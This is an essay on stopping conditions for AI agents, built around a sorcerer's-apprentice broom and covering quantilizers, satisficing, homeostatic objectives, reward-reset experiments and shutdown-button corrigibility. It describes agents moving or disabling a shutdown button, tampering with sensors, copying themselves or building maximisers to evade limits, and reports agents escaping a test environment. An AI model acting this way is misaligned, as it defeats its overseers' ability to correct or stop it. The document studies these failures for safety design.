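All the extra buckets together can add at most 0.001. But doing nothing adds 0, so any plan that stops after some number of buckets scores slightly lower than a plan with one more. The water on the floor doesn't lower the broom's score, because the scoring line has no term for it.

The exact halving is only for convenience, since any gain above 0 would be enough. The extra effort could also go into something other than adding water. A broom unsure of its camera might fetch a second one, and a broom that saw some chance of breaking down might enchant more brooms. Yudkowsky explained the crowd of brooms in *Fantasia* this way in the talk that MIRI transcribed.

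If the apprentice had written a utility function that gave a point for every bucket, anyone could have predicted the flood. Soares observes that the apprentice's actual function looks modest, and that it becomes open-ended only because the program maximises expected utility. A thirsty mouse avoids this problem because its thirst fades even if it isn't certain it has drunk enough.

### Deadlines

The apprentice's line already contains a deadline, which helps somewhat. Water added after 1 pm cannot affect whether the cauldron was full by then, so the broom gains nothing by continuing to pour. Until 1 pm, however, it will use all the time available.

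After 1 pm, every action scores the same, so the broom has no reason to keep pouring or to return to its cupboard. Arbital notes that such a goal doesn't forbid it from destroying the world that afternoon. A more ordinary problem is that work done before the deadline can have effects after it. At 12:50 the broom could divert a stream through the workshop door to make a full cauldron at 1 pm more likely. The cellar would be under water by evening, but this wouldn't affect the score because it happens after 1 pm. A useful deadline therefore has to end the broom's activity as well as the scoring, including any process the broom has started.

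Another kind of time limit restricts how far ahead the agent plans. *MONA* (2025) describes agents that optimise only over a short horizon, while an overseer who looks further ahead approves or disapproves of their steps. The aim is to prevent reward hacks that take several steps to set up. The paper treats the horizon as a setting that trades performance against safety. It offers no guarantee, because an agent can still stumble on a long hack by accident, but accidental hacks are much less dangerous than deliberate ones because an agent is unlikely to find a plan that looks good and turns out badly by chance. However, a short horizon would not help the apprentice much. Each bucket raises the broom's score straight away, so even a broom that plans one bucket at a time will keep pouring.

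### A price on each bucket

The apprentice could instead charge the broom for its effort. Suppose he deducts 0.0001 for every bucket.

| Extra bucket | Gain | Cost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | +0.0004 |
| Second | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | +0.00015 |
| Third | 0.000125 | 0.0001 | +0.000025 |
| Fourth | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 | −0.0000375 |

The broom now stops after three extra buckets, and the apprentice does not have to get the penalty per bucket exactly right. Filling the cauldron takes ten buckets, and at any penalty between 0.0005 and 0.0999 the broom would carry only those ten. Above 0.0999, the total penalty would outweigh the value of filling the cauldron, and the broom would carry no buckets at all. A penalty of 0.00001, a tenth of the apprentice's, would lead to six extra buckets.

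Deliberation needs a stopping condition too, or an agent might keep planning instead of acting. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) includes a penalty for planning in the agent's utility function, so the agent stops searching when the gain from more planning no longer exceeds the added penalty. The paper includes a proof that this rule is the best one for the agent, given what other agents do, if it searches by small improvements and each extra unit of planning adds at least as large a penalty as the last.

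The broom can get around this remedy by finding methods the apprentice forgot to penalize. Diverting the stream uses no buckets, and buckets carried by a second broom don't count against the first. If the penalty applies to each trip with a bucket of any size, the broom may carry a bathtub. The apprentice has to penalize every relevant harm and use of resources, which brings him back to the list that is so hard to finish. The side-effect penalties described earlier apply to change in general, but the broom will also work as hard as it can to reduce that kind of penalty. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, warns that an agent might do strange things to push its measured impact to exactly zero.

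### Accepting a good enough plan

People usually settle for less than the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once they find one that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Here, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.

The apprentice has already capped the broom's utility function, but the broom still prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts either, so it can choose a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and do nothing more.

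It can also choose to flood the workshop, which is even surer to fill the cauldron and so also passes. The threshold sets a minimum and no maximum. The apprentice's original two routes reveal another difficulty:

| Plan | Chance of success by 1 pm | Acceptable at 0.90? | Acceptable at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| Library, with an even chance of soaked books | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
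| Divert the stream and flood the workshop | 0.9999 | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 0.95 rules out the only plan the apprentice would like, even though it sounds cautious. If he demands more certainty than ordinary methods can provide, only extraordinary methods remain. Foraging animals show something similar. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected to get less than they needed, and reliable ones when they expected to get enough.

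At 0.90 all three plans pass, so the threshold does not determine which one the broom will choose. Readers pointed out in the discussion under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) that a satisficer is not fully defined until somebody specifies how it chooses between acceptable plans. If the broom considers simple, familiar plans first and takes the first that passes, it will probably use the courtyard. But it is often just as easy to program the broom to take the highest-scoring plan, and then the threshold makes no difference.

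One of two traps described in the same discussion involves a satisficer whose utility has no cap. Suppose the broom's utility were the number of buckets delivered, with a threshold of nine. A one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion buckets has an expected value of ten, so the broom could accept that gamble and almost certainly deliver nothing. The apprentice's cap prevents this because an expected utility of 0.95 requires at least a 95% chance of success.

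The other problem arises when a designer tries to make the agent stay satisfied. If the broom must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold again, it can fill the cauldron and then smash its own camera, so that no new information gives it reason to doubt that the cauldron is full.

### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise version of satisficing called a quantilizer, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer begins with a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions and how likely each one is under some trusted source. For the broom, this could be what human servants do when asked to fill a cauldron. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

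With q = 1, the broom simply imitates the servants. As q approaches 0, it comes to pick the highest-scoring action that any servant might take. In between, there is a limit on how much more likely any action can become. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes it as

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

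Suppose flooding the workshop is the surest way to fill the cauldron, but only 1 servant in 100,000 would do it. A maximiser would flood the workshop every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so with a probability of at most 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The apprentice does not have to foresee the flood or assign it a penalty. The same limit applies to every other harm that the servants rarely cause, including any he has never thought of. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, a designer can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

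Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how much harm a flood does. If the broom works every day, the apprentice should expect about one flood every three years. That may be tolerable if a flood only wets the floor, but not if it drowns the household.

Choosing q is difficult because a smaller value nearly always looks better on the written objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a small model with five possible outputs, in which the output with the highest proxy score is rare and almost worthless. When an optimiser pushed harder on the proxy, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. Quantilizing over the same five outputs gives these averages:

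| q | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 0.826 | 0.793 |
| 0.1 | 0.852 | 0.685 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.250 |

A moderate q more than doubles the true reward, but q = 0.01 does worse than imitation. The proxy score increases with each row of the table, so a designer who could see only that score would pick the last row, which has the lowest true reward.

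The protection also weakens when an agent makes many separate decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two actions, and a servant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each one, so the chance of both is 1 in a million. If the broom quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.01, the chance of each action can rise to 1 in 10 and the chance of disaster to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. If it treats the pair as a single decision, the chance of disaster can rise only to 1 in 10,000. The apprentice would therefore need to quantilize over whole days of work, and good data is harder to collect for whole days than for single trips.

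Carey worked out when a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. He divided an action's real value into the written score and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be harmful, and that harm averages k when people do the job, then a quantilizer's average real value is at least its average written score minus k/q. With k = 0.001, the average hidden loss is at most 0.01 at q = 0.1 and at most 0.1 at q = 0.01.

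If the hidden part can also be hugely beneficial, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose 1 servant in 1,000 does hidden harm worth −1,000 and another 1 in 1,000 does hidden good worth +1,000, so the servants' hidden effects average zero. If the harmful action has a high written score and the beneficial one has a low score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose the harmful action 10% of the time and never choose the beneficial one, for an average of −100. In this case only imitation has a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey judges that fully general, autonomous work is probably like this, because ordinary actions can have large and distant effects. He leaves open whether some narrower tasks meet the conditions.

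His experiments were only partly encouraging. In three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, he compared quantilizers with agents that maximised the reward and agents that imitated human play. One task was to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line, with a reward for being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. Maximisers exploited the reward in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned from a sample of human play, so they only approximated the agents in the theorem.

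*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the safety gained from these methods is unlikely to justify the lost performance, because weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, including the planning that would have been useful. The objection is strong for open-ended work such as research, where a better answer is always worth having. It is much weaker for the cauldron, since the apprentice loses almost nothing if the broom accepts a 99.9% chance of filling it instead of a 99.99% one.

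### Task-like goals

Arbital calls a goal a task if an agent can meet it as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits. "Make it as likely as possible that this cauldron is full by 1 pm" is limited in space and time but not in effort, so it is not a task either. "Carry out a plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron by 1 pm" seems to be a task, because once the plan reaches 95%, more effort would not meet the goal more fully. Two problems remain even if the apprentice writes the goal this way.

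A part of the broom's program may have a goal that is not a task. Soares gives the example of a subprocess that optimises memory use. In the broom, it might be the part that estimates the water level, if a programmer told it to make the estimate as accurate as possible. After the main program had met its goal, this part could still improve its estimate by measuring again, and might keep sending the broom back to the cauldron to do so. How much this matters depends on what the part can do. A memory manager that can only rearrange data inside the computer may waste time, but it won't cause a flood. Parts that can direct the broom, spend resources or start other programs are dangerous, and each needs its own stopping condition.

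A satisficer may also build a maximiser to do its work. Armstrong argued that a maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, so if the satisficer has any plan that reaches its threshold, handing the job to a maximiser will reach it too. For a program that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be easier than working out a complicated plan. He concluded that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a way to forbid them from building or becoming maximisers.

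His title overstates his argument, which shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. If an ordinary plan is already good enough, the broom has no reason to look for another. A good explanation on LessWrong is that a satisficer approves of its present way of choosing but also approves of others, so it has no reason to stay as it is.

One of Armstrong's readers did find a case where a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected prize is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10) / 2 = 9. She therefore rewrites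 herself as a maximiser. Another reader correctly replied that she would not need to if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance. However, she would have to commit to the maximiser's strategy.

In the simplest version of the problem, the broom enchants a second broom with the order "make sure the cauldron is full", judges that this gives a better than 95% chance of success, and stops. The first broom has fully met its goal with very little effort, but the second broom floods the workshop.

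A rule against building maximisers is hard to write because the boundary is unclear. Even a thermostat, to use an example from LessWrong, forces part of the world towards a target, and nobody would want to forbid thermostats. A quantilizer handles the problem better. If servants almost never delegate their work to a maximiser, a quantilizer based on their behaviour rarely will either, which MIRI presents as an advantage over simple satisficing. The base distribution still matters. If the apprentice bases it on apprentices, and 1 in 1,000 of them would enchant a broom, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have up to a 1 in 10 chance of doing the same.

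LessWrong recommends combining a small goal, mild optimisation and a penalty for side effects, since each prevents some failures that the others allow. An agent with only a small goal may put enormous effort into making sure it achieves that goal. An agent with only mild optimisation doesn't try hard, but it may still find an easy plan with terrible effects.

### When outside limits are enough

Most existing machines have no carefully written stopping condition and still stop, because a program runs out of time, steps or memory, or somebody turns it off. The broom's endless series of buckets would also end on a real computer. After about 45 halvings of the probability's distance from 1, the usual number format rounds the probability to exactly 1, and more water would add nothing to the score. Critics can reasonably say that the flooded workshop is a problem for an ideal reasoner with unlimited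 resources.

Marklund and colleagues proved that restricting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results, but the designer has to find that amount. The limit of forty-five extra buckets is an accident of computer arithmetic, and a workshop may flood after ten. A maximiser also tends to use whatever it is allowed. If the apprentice permits 1,000 buckets because some jobs need that many, the broom may pour 1,000 into a cauldron that holds ten.

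A limit is enough by itself if the worst the agent could do within it is tolerable. A chess program searches as hard as it can for three minutes, but it can then only make a legal move, so it needs no other restriction. A limit of 15 buckets is enough for the broom if the workshop drain can handle five buckets of spilled water. The limit must also cover everything the agent starts, including other brooms and diverted streams, and stopping the agent suddenly must be safe.

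The agent must also be unable to change the limit, which is harder to ensure as agents become more capable. Suppose a float in the cauldron cuts the broom's power at the 90% mark. This works reliably with a simple broom. But a broom that plans ahead, and is scored on the probability that it fills the cauldron, can raise that probability by holding the float down and continuing to pour. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's restricted test environment and attacked the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. That environment restricted access rather than effort, but a step limit enforced by similar software could fail in the same way. If agents can reach their own controls, a designer needs both a limit and a goal that is complete at some point.

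### A checklist for the broom

The apprentice should decide five things before he enchants the broom. He should also decide what happens if the broom fails to fill the cauldron in time, because otherwise it may take extreme measures as the deadline approaches. If it fails, it should stop anyway and report that the cauldron is not full.

| Item | What the apprentice might write | What it is meant to prevent |
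|---|---|---|
| Success test | The water is at or above the 90% mark on two readings a minute apart. After that, more certainty has no value. | Endless buckets to remove the last doubt |
| Who measures it | The cook reads the mark. The broom may not touch the mark, block the cook's view or rely on its own estimate. | A raised float or a smashed camera |
| Deadline | All work ends at 1 pm, whether or not the cauldron is full. | Activity that continues because the score no longer counts it |
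| Budget | At most 15 buckets of standard size and one hour of planning, including anything done by helpers the broom starts. | Bathtubs, second brooms and mornings spent calculating |
| State to leave behind | The broom is in the cupboard, the bucket is empty, the doors are shut, the stream is in its bed, and nothing the broom started is still running. | Damage that begins after the broom has stopped |

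## Objectives modelled on bodily regulation

The apprentice's checklist limits the broom's goal from outside. A designer can also build the stopping condition into the score by penalising the broom for too much water as well as too little. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher who has argued since 2017 for objectives that penalise both extremes, calls them homeostatic, after the process that keeps an animal's temperature steady. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he proposes giving a machine several of these objectives at once instead of one quantity to maximise.

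### The case for several bounded targets

Pihlakas starts from the fact that too much of most things a body needs is harmful in itself, not only because it uses up resources. Eating twice as much as usual does a person no good, and it doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. A score that keeps rising with the amount of food therefore misrepresents what the person needs. The homeostatic objective he proposes is stricter than satisficing, which sets no upper limit. It gives a flood a lower score than a full cauldron.

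He also argues that a machine with bounded targets has little to gain from drastic action once it has reached them all, because it already has the best possible score. When it has several targets, each step towards one of them is worth less than the step before, so its effort shifts to whichever target is furthest from being met.

The usual formula is a sum of squared distances:

score = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

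Here xᵢ is the current value of quantity i, xᵢ* is its set point, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that quantity matters. Squaring makes one large departure count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Others have made related proposals, not always for the same purpose. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) uses a squared distance to regulate a learning program's internal state, including a variable called stress. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each internal variable, such as a robot's energy or temperature, a preferred range instead of a single point. Both are mainly about the machine's condition, while Pihlakas wants targets for the tasks people give it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They would replace optimisation with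 satisficing and cap resource use.

### A homeostatic objective for the broom

Suppose the apprentice wants ten buckets of water in the cauldron, which is all it holds, and ten logs in the basket by the fire. He could write:

score = −(c − 10)² − (l − 10)²

where c is the number of buckets of water in the cauldron, counting any that has run over the brim, and l is the number of logs. The water part of the score looks like this:

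| Buckets | Score for water | Change made by the last bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4 | +5 |
| 9 | −1 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 | +1 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | −4 | −3 |

This solves the problem of the endless buckets. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron holds ten buckets, with a 0.1% chance that it holds only nine. If it does nothing, its expected score for water is −0.001. If it adds a bucket, its expected score is 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × 0 = −0.999. The broom therefore stops, whereas under the apprentice's original line the same small doubt was a reason to pour.

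The broom also has to divide its time between the two targets. At the start, the first bucket and the first log are each worth 100 − 81 = 19 points. After five buckets and no logs, the next bucket is worth only 25 − 16 = 9, so the broom gains more by fetching a log. If the score were the number of buckets plus the number of logs, each would always be worth 1, and the broom would keep fetching whichever was quicker for as long as it could.

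In Keramati and Gutkin's drive model, satisfying hunger raises the value of satisfying thirst, and vice versa. The apprentice's two needs interact this way only if the apprentice takes the square root of the total penalty. The first log is then worth 0.69 points when the cauldron is empty and 1 point when it is full.

Pihlakas points out that an agent balancing several needs would get too little food and water if it always served the most urgent need, because it would keep running back and forth between the two. If the well and the woodshed are at opposite ends of the yard, the apprentice has to let the broom neglect one target for a while.

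The score also has no lower limit, although it can't rise above 0. If a prankster piles 50 logs into the basket, the penalty is 40² = 1,600, sixteen times the penalty for an empty cauldron, and drastic ways of getting rid of logs start to look worthwhile. The apprentice could cap the penalty, but once the penalty reached the cap, the broom would have no reason to stop the situation from getting worse.

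### Choosing the set points and weights

The new objective still has no term for the sorcerer's books, so the broom will take the short cut through the library if that improves its chance of filling the cauldron. Pihlakas would add targets of zero for harms, such as the number of people hurt. The apprentice could subtract b², where b is the number of soaked books. But the broom would lose 100 points for an empty cauldron and only 81 for nine soaked books, so it would soak nine books if it had no other way to fill the cauldron. The apprentice has to think of including the books and then give them a bigger weight.

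Each set point can also be wrong. If he writes 20 instead of 10 for the water, the broom will pour ten buckets over the brim before it stops, which is still a flood, though much better than an endless one. If the cauldron leaks faster than the broom can carry water, the broom will never reach its target and will never stop. Pihlakas notes that a need the agent cannot meet stays the furthest from its target and takes all the agent's attention, so the agent must have some way to give up on it.

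According to *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), homeostatic set points are not arbitrary, because an agent's survival depends on them. This is true of an animal's blood sugar and perhaps of a robot's battery charge. The apprentice cannot choose a water level this way, because the broom would survive equally well with any amount of water in the cauldron.

Pihlakas replies that he meant homeostasis as only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He also says he has used such penalties for years in staff-scheduling software. This suggests that people can choose workable targets and weights in a familiar field, although he gives no figures. It is weaker evidence that they could do so for a machine with so many possible actions that its designer can't list what they might affect.

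### Certainty and delegation

A homeostatic objective is still a utility function that an agent can maximise. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) expresses Keramati and Gutkin's drive as a problem of this kind, in which the agent minimises its expected distance from the set point. This objective keeps the broom from overfilling the cauldron, but the broom still had an expected penalty of 0.001 when it stopped pouring, and it could keep working to reduce that penalty. It could check the level again with a second camera and add a bucket only if one was missing, or guard the cauldron from the cook, who might dip a jug in it.

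Pihlakas answers that other needs soon become more important. While the log basket is empty, adding a log is worth 19 points and another check is worth at most 0.001. But this works only while some other need is unmet. Once the basket is full too, the broom will go back to checking for the extra 0.001, unless the apprentice has also made effort reduce its score.

His other answer is that nobody who asks for 100 paperclips wants a machine to keep the number at 100 for ever, since people will come and take them away. The apprentice can therefore score the water once, at 1 pm, so that the broom has no reason to guard it afterwards. This is sensible, but it is the deadline that removes that reason, and the apprentice could have written a deadline without any set points.

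A reader's comment on Pihlakas's essay raised a problem with penalising effort. Suppose a machine's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It would not build a fortress around the bin itself, but it could rent a server, copy its own program, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Giving the machine other needs would not prevent this, because the original could attend to them while the copy worked.

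Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that making a copy takes resources, that a properly built copy would keep all the original's targets and stop when the wall was no longer worth the resources, and that the original would be held responsible for what its copy did. The last two replies describe how the machine ought to behave, but don't show that its score gives it a reason to. Legal responsibility affects the machine's choices only if its objective accounts for it.

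The homeostatic score gives the broom a reason, which a satisficer lacks, not to order a second broom simply to make sure the cauldron is full. The score depends on the amount of water, however it got there, so the first broom would lose points if the second flooded the workshop. But the first broom could still order a second one to keep the water at exactly ten buckets by any means, and damage to anything outside the formula would not lower its score. How well the score guards against delegation therefore depends on how complete the apprentice's list of targets is.

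Another reader thought the design would suit agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and can't make many copies of themselves. The argument seems to support the design only for such agents.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Animals can get trapped seeking rewards that meet no real need, like the rats that pressed a lever to send a current to their brains. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether an artificial agent with bounded needs would fall into a similar trap. The main task was DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and less the longer it takes.

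Metoyer added three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view reduces the first need by 0.1, picking something up reduces the second to zero, and opening or closing the door reduces the third to zero. Drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent's extra reward at each step is the fall in drive.

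The total extra reward cannot exceed the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As with the hungry animal, the intermediate levels of drive cancel out when the rewards are added, so the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, and drive is never negative. Discounting later rewards does not raise this limit.

He then gave the agent an action that sets all three needs to zero. The proof still applies, because zero is one of the values drive can take. The agent therefore cannot get more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it uses the reset.

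Metoyer trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The agents learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none with it.

The best policy under the written reward would have solved the task, but PPO failed to find it. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, and the trained agents earned about 0.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of DoorKey and found that every one had a solution worth at least 1.46 after discounting. These solutions used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal.

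The agents did not overuse the reset either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they used the reset less often than random choice would have. Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already met the agents' needs too well. An agent that picks among its seven actions at random resets its needs about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps them low and should earn nearly all of the 0.75. The rare reward for reaching the goal then competes with frequent small rewards for resetting. He did not test this explanation.

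Charging for the reset solved the problem. He tried several prices in one version of DoorKey, with 20 runs each:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per use, 91 random resets would subtract about 9 points, far more than the agent could ever regain through its needs. In the same version of the task, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. The needs therefore helped when the agent could not reset them, but did more harm than good when it could reset them without a penalty.

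Metoyer wrote down his predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. In one of these, he expected that with a penalty of 0.1 agents would keep resetting and only 3 of 20 runs would succeed. He also expected agents to learn faster when their needs kept growing, but they did not. The calculation that the best policy solves the task came after the experiments, but it is a mathematical result, so its validity does not depend on his having predicted it. The results cover two small tasks and one learning method with nearly fixed settings, so other learners might do better.

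An agent with several needs may not learn to balance them, even when its reward formula makes balance the best policy. When the needs in DoorKey grew quickly, many agents without a reset learned to pick up the key and drop it repeatedly. In the runs Metoyer examined, this kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, and the agents' total reward from their needs was negative. Metoyer had predicted the same habit in the second task, but there it appeared early in training and then faded.

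For the apprentice, the equivalent of the reset is the float in the cauldron. If the broom can push the float to the ten-bucket mark, a target of ten prevents a flood but does not ensure that the cauldron contains any water. He needs to put the float out of the broom's reach, or at least make the penalty for moving it larger than the gain.

### Language models with two targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised 2026) tested whether language models keep to bounded targets described in words. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were each run ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current state and the rewards for its last action, then replied with one or two numbers.

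The tasks were:

- Harvest potatoes that regrow more slowly when fewer are left.
- Keep one bodily quantity near its target while it drifts at random.
- Keep two such quantities near their targets.
- Divide ten units a step between two goods, each of which brings less reward the more the model already has.

Both models usually managed the single target. With potatoes, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, and GPT-4o mini tended to take too few and repeat a pattern such as 2, 3, 4 long after the stock had reached its maximum. The most striking failures came when there were two things to balance. These are some of the runs that the researchers published in detail:

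| Model | Task | Drift began | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Two targets of 100 | Step 42 | 5 and 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini | Two targets of 100 | Step 67 | 3 and 131 above target |
| GPT-4o mini | Two targets of 100 | Step 8 | 3 and 10,978 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two goods | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini | Two goods, with advice to balance them | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

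At the end of the third run, the model was still adjusting the first quantity sensibly, but it was consuming over 300 units at a time for the second, which it should have left alone. In the fourth, an even division would have given 615 of each good. Advice to balance the two goods improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate kinds of failure. They report no overall failure rate, and some runs went well to the end, so the table does not show how often a model drifts. They also instructed the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged the models to push numbers up, although the rewards penalised going over a target.

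The researchers offer several possible explanations. A model may copy its own recent answers, so that a few large numbers lead to more. It may also have learned from training that more reward is always better, or that goals add up. When each goal adds to the total at a fixed rate, the best plan is often to put everything into the goal with the highest rate. The summary of a later version of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation, but says nobody knows why the failure occurs only with more than one objective.

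Much stronger models have since replaced both of these, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current ones. Language-model agents are still known to wander from their original goal during long tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift, but it is a broader problem than chasing a single number. *BioBlue* is therefore best read as a finding about small, older models.

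The experiment also tests only part of Pihlakas's proposal. He wants developers to train models on scores that penalise excess, but these models had already been trained and received the targets only in their instructions. A few lines of ordinary code could have kept both quantities near their targets by consuming only what was missing. Where a designer can measure a quantity and knows its limit, having such code block the excess is safer than relying on the model to keep track of the target.

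## Making the agent stop when it is told to

The stopping conditions described so far depend on what the apprentice foresaw. But if he looks in at noon and sees water spreading towards the library, he needs to stop the broom mid-job, for a reason he never wrote down. Suppose he fits the broom with a button that suspends it.

### Why the broom would avoid the button

His original scoring line gives the broom a reason to keep him away from the button. Left alone, the broom has a 0.96 chance of filling the cauldron by 1 pm. If he suspends it at noon, the chance is 0. If the broom expects a 0.5 chance that he will press the button, its expected utility is 0.48. Moving the button to a high shelf would take a few minutes and lower the broom's chance of filling the cauldron to 0.95, but it would put the button out of his reach. A planner that maximises expected utility therefore moves the button,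 even with no fear of death.

The reason can be weak. If the broom estimates only a 1% chance that he will press the button, leaving the button where it is scores 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504, slightly better than 0.95. A machine that cannot predict or affect its own shutdown has no such reason. A chess program, for example, searches only over moves on the board, none of which affects its power supply. Soares mentions the possible approach of limiting a system to approved subjects that exclude its own shutdown. This would be hard to use with a broom that has to plan its work around the people in the room.

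### A second goal for the button

The obvious repair is to mention the button in the utility function. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky wrote it roughly like this:

- If nobody has pressed the button, utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise.
- If somebody has pressed it, utility is 1 if the broom has suspended itself and stopped everything it was doing, and 0 otherwise.

"Suspended" is hard to define. A broom could stop moving but leave a helper to fill the cauldron, which would satisfy its utility function whether or not the button was on. Even a perfect definition would leave the broom with a reason to interfere with the button. Suspending itself is easy, so suppose it would succeed with probability 0.999. Its expected utility is then 0.999 if somebody presses the button and 0.96 if nobody does, so it has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave badly enough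 that the apprentice presses it. If suspension were risky and worked only 90% of the time, the broom would instead have a reason to keep anyone from pressing the button.

Soares gives three conditions for a good solution:

- An operator can switch the system between its normal goal and the goal of being suspended.
- The system has no incentive to control which goal is active.
- If its normal work might accidentally damage the operator's ability to switch, it has an incentive to prevent that.

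The original scoring line fails the first condition because it contains no second goal to switch to. Adding the goal of being suspended meets the first condition but violates the second, because the broom then has a preference about who presses the button and when.

### Equal scores with the button on or off

The next attempt adds a balancing term, θ, to the score for being suspended:

θ = best expected normal utility − best expected suspend utility

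With the numbers above, θ is 0.96 − 0.999 = −0.039. The broom now expects a utility of 0.96 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has nothing to gain by interfering. This approach, called utility indifference, meets the second condition but violates the third.

Suppose steam from the cauldron is rotting the wire that connects the button to the broom. Repairing the wire would take the broom a few minutes and lower the chance of a full cauldron from 0.96 to 0.95. If the broom doesn't repair it, the chance that pressing the button suspends the broom will fall to 0.10.

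| | Repair the wire | Let it rot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if nobody presses the button | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Chance of suspension if somebody presses it | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| θ | −0.049 | +0.86 |
| Expected score if somebody presses it | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Letting the wire rot scores higher in both cases. The balancing term exactly offsets the damage to the button, so the broom acts as if the probability of anyone pressing the button were 0. It won't sabotage the button, but it will accept a software update that deletes the button's code, or build helpers that ignore the button.

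Yudkowsky described another attempt, which looks for a policy that is best given how likely that policy itself makes a button press. Often no such policy exists. Suppose the apprentice presses the button only if the broom has made no preparations to suspend itself. If the broom prepares, he won't press, so the preparations are wasted. If it doesn't prepare, he will press, so it should have prepared. A more elaborate version has solutions, but Yudkowsky called them odd. He considered the problem open in 2016, and a year later Soares still knew of no method that met all three conditions.

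### The off-switch game

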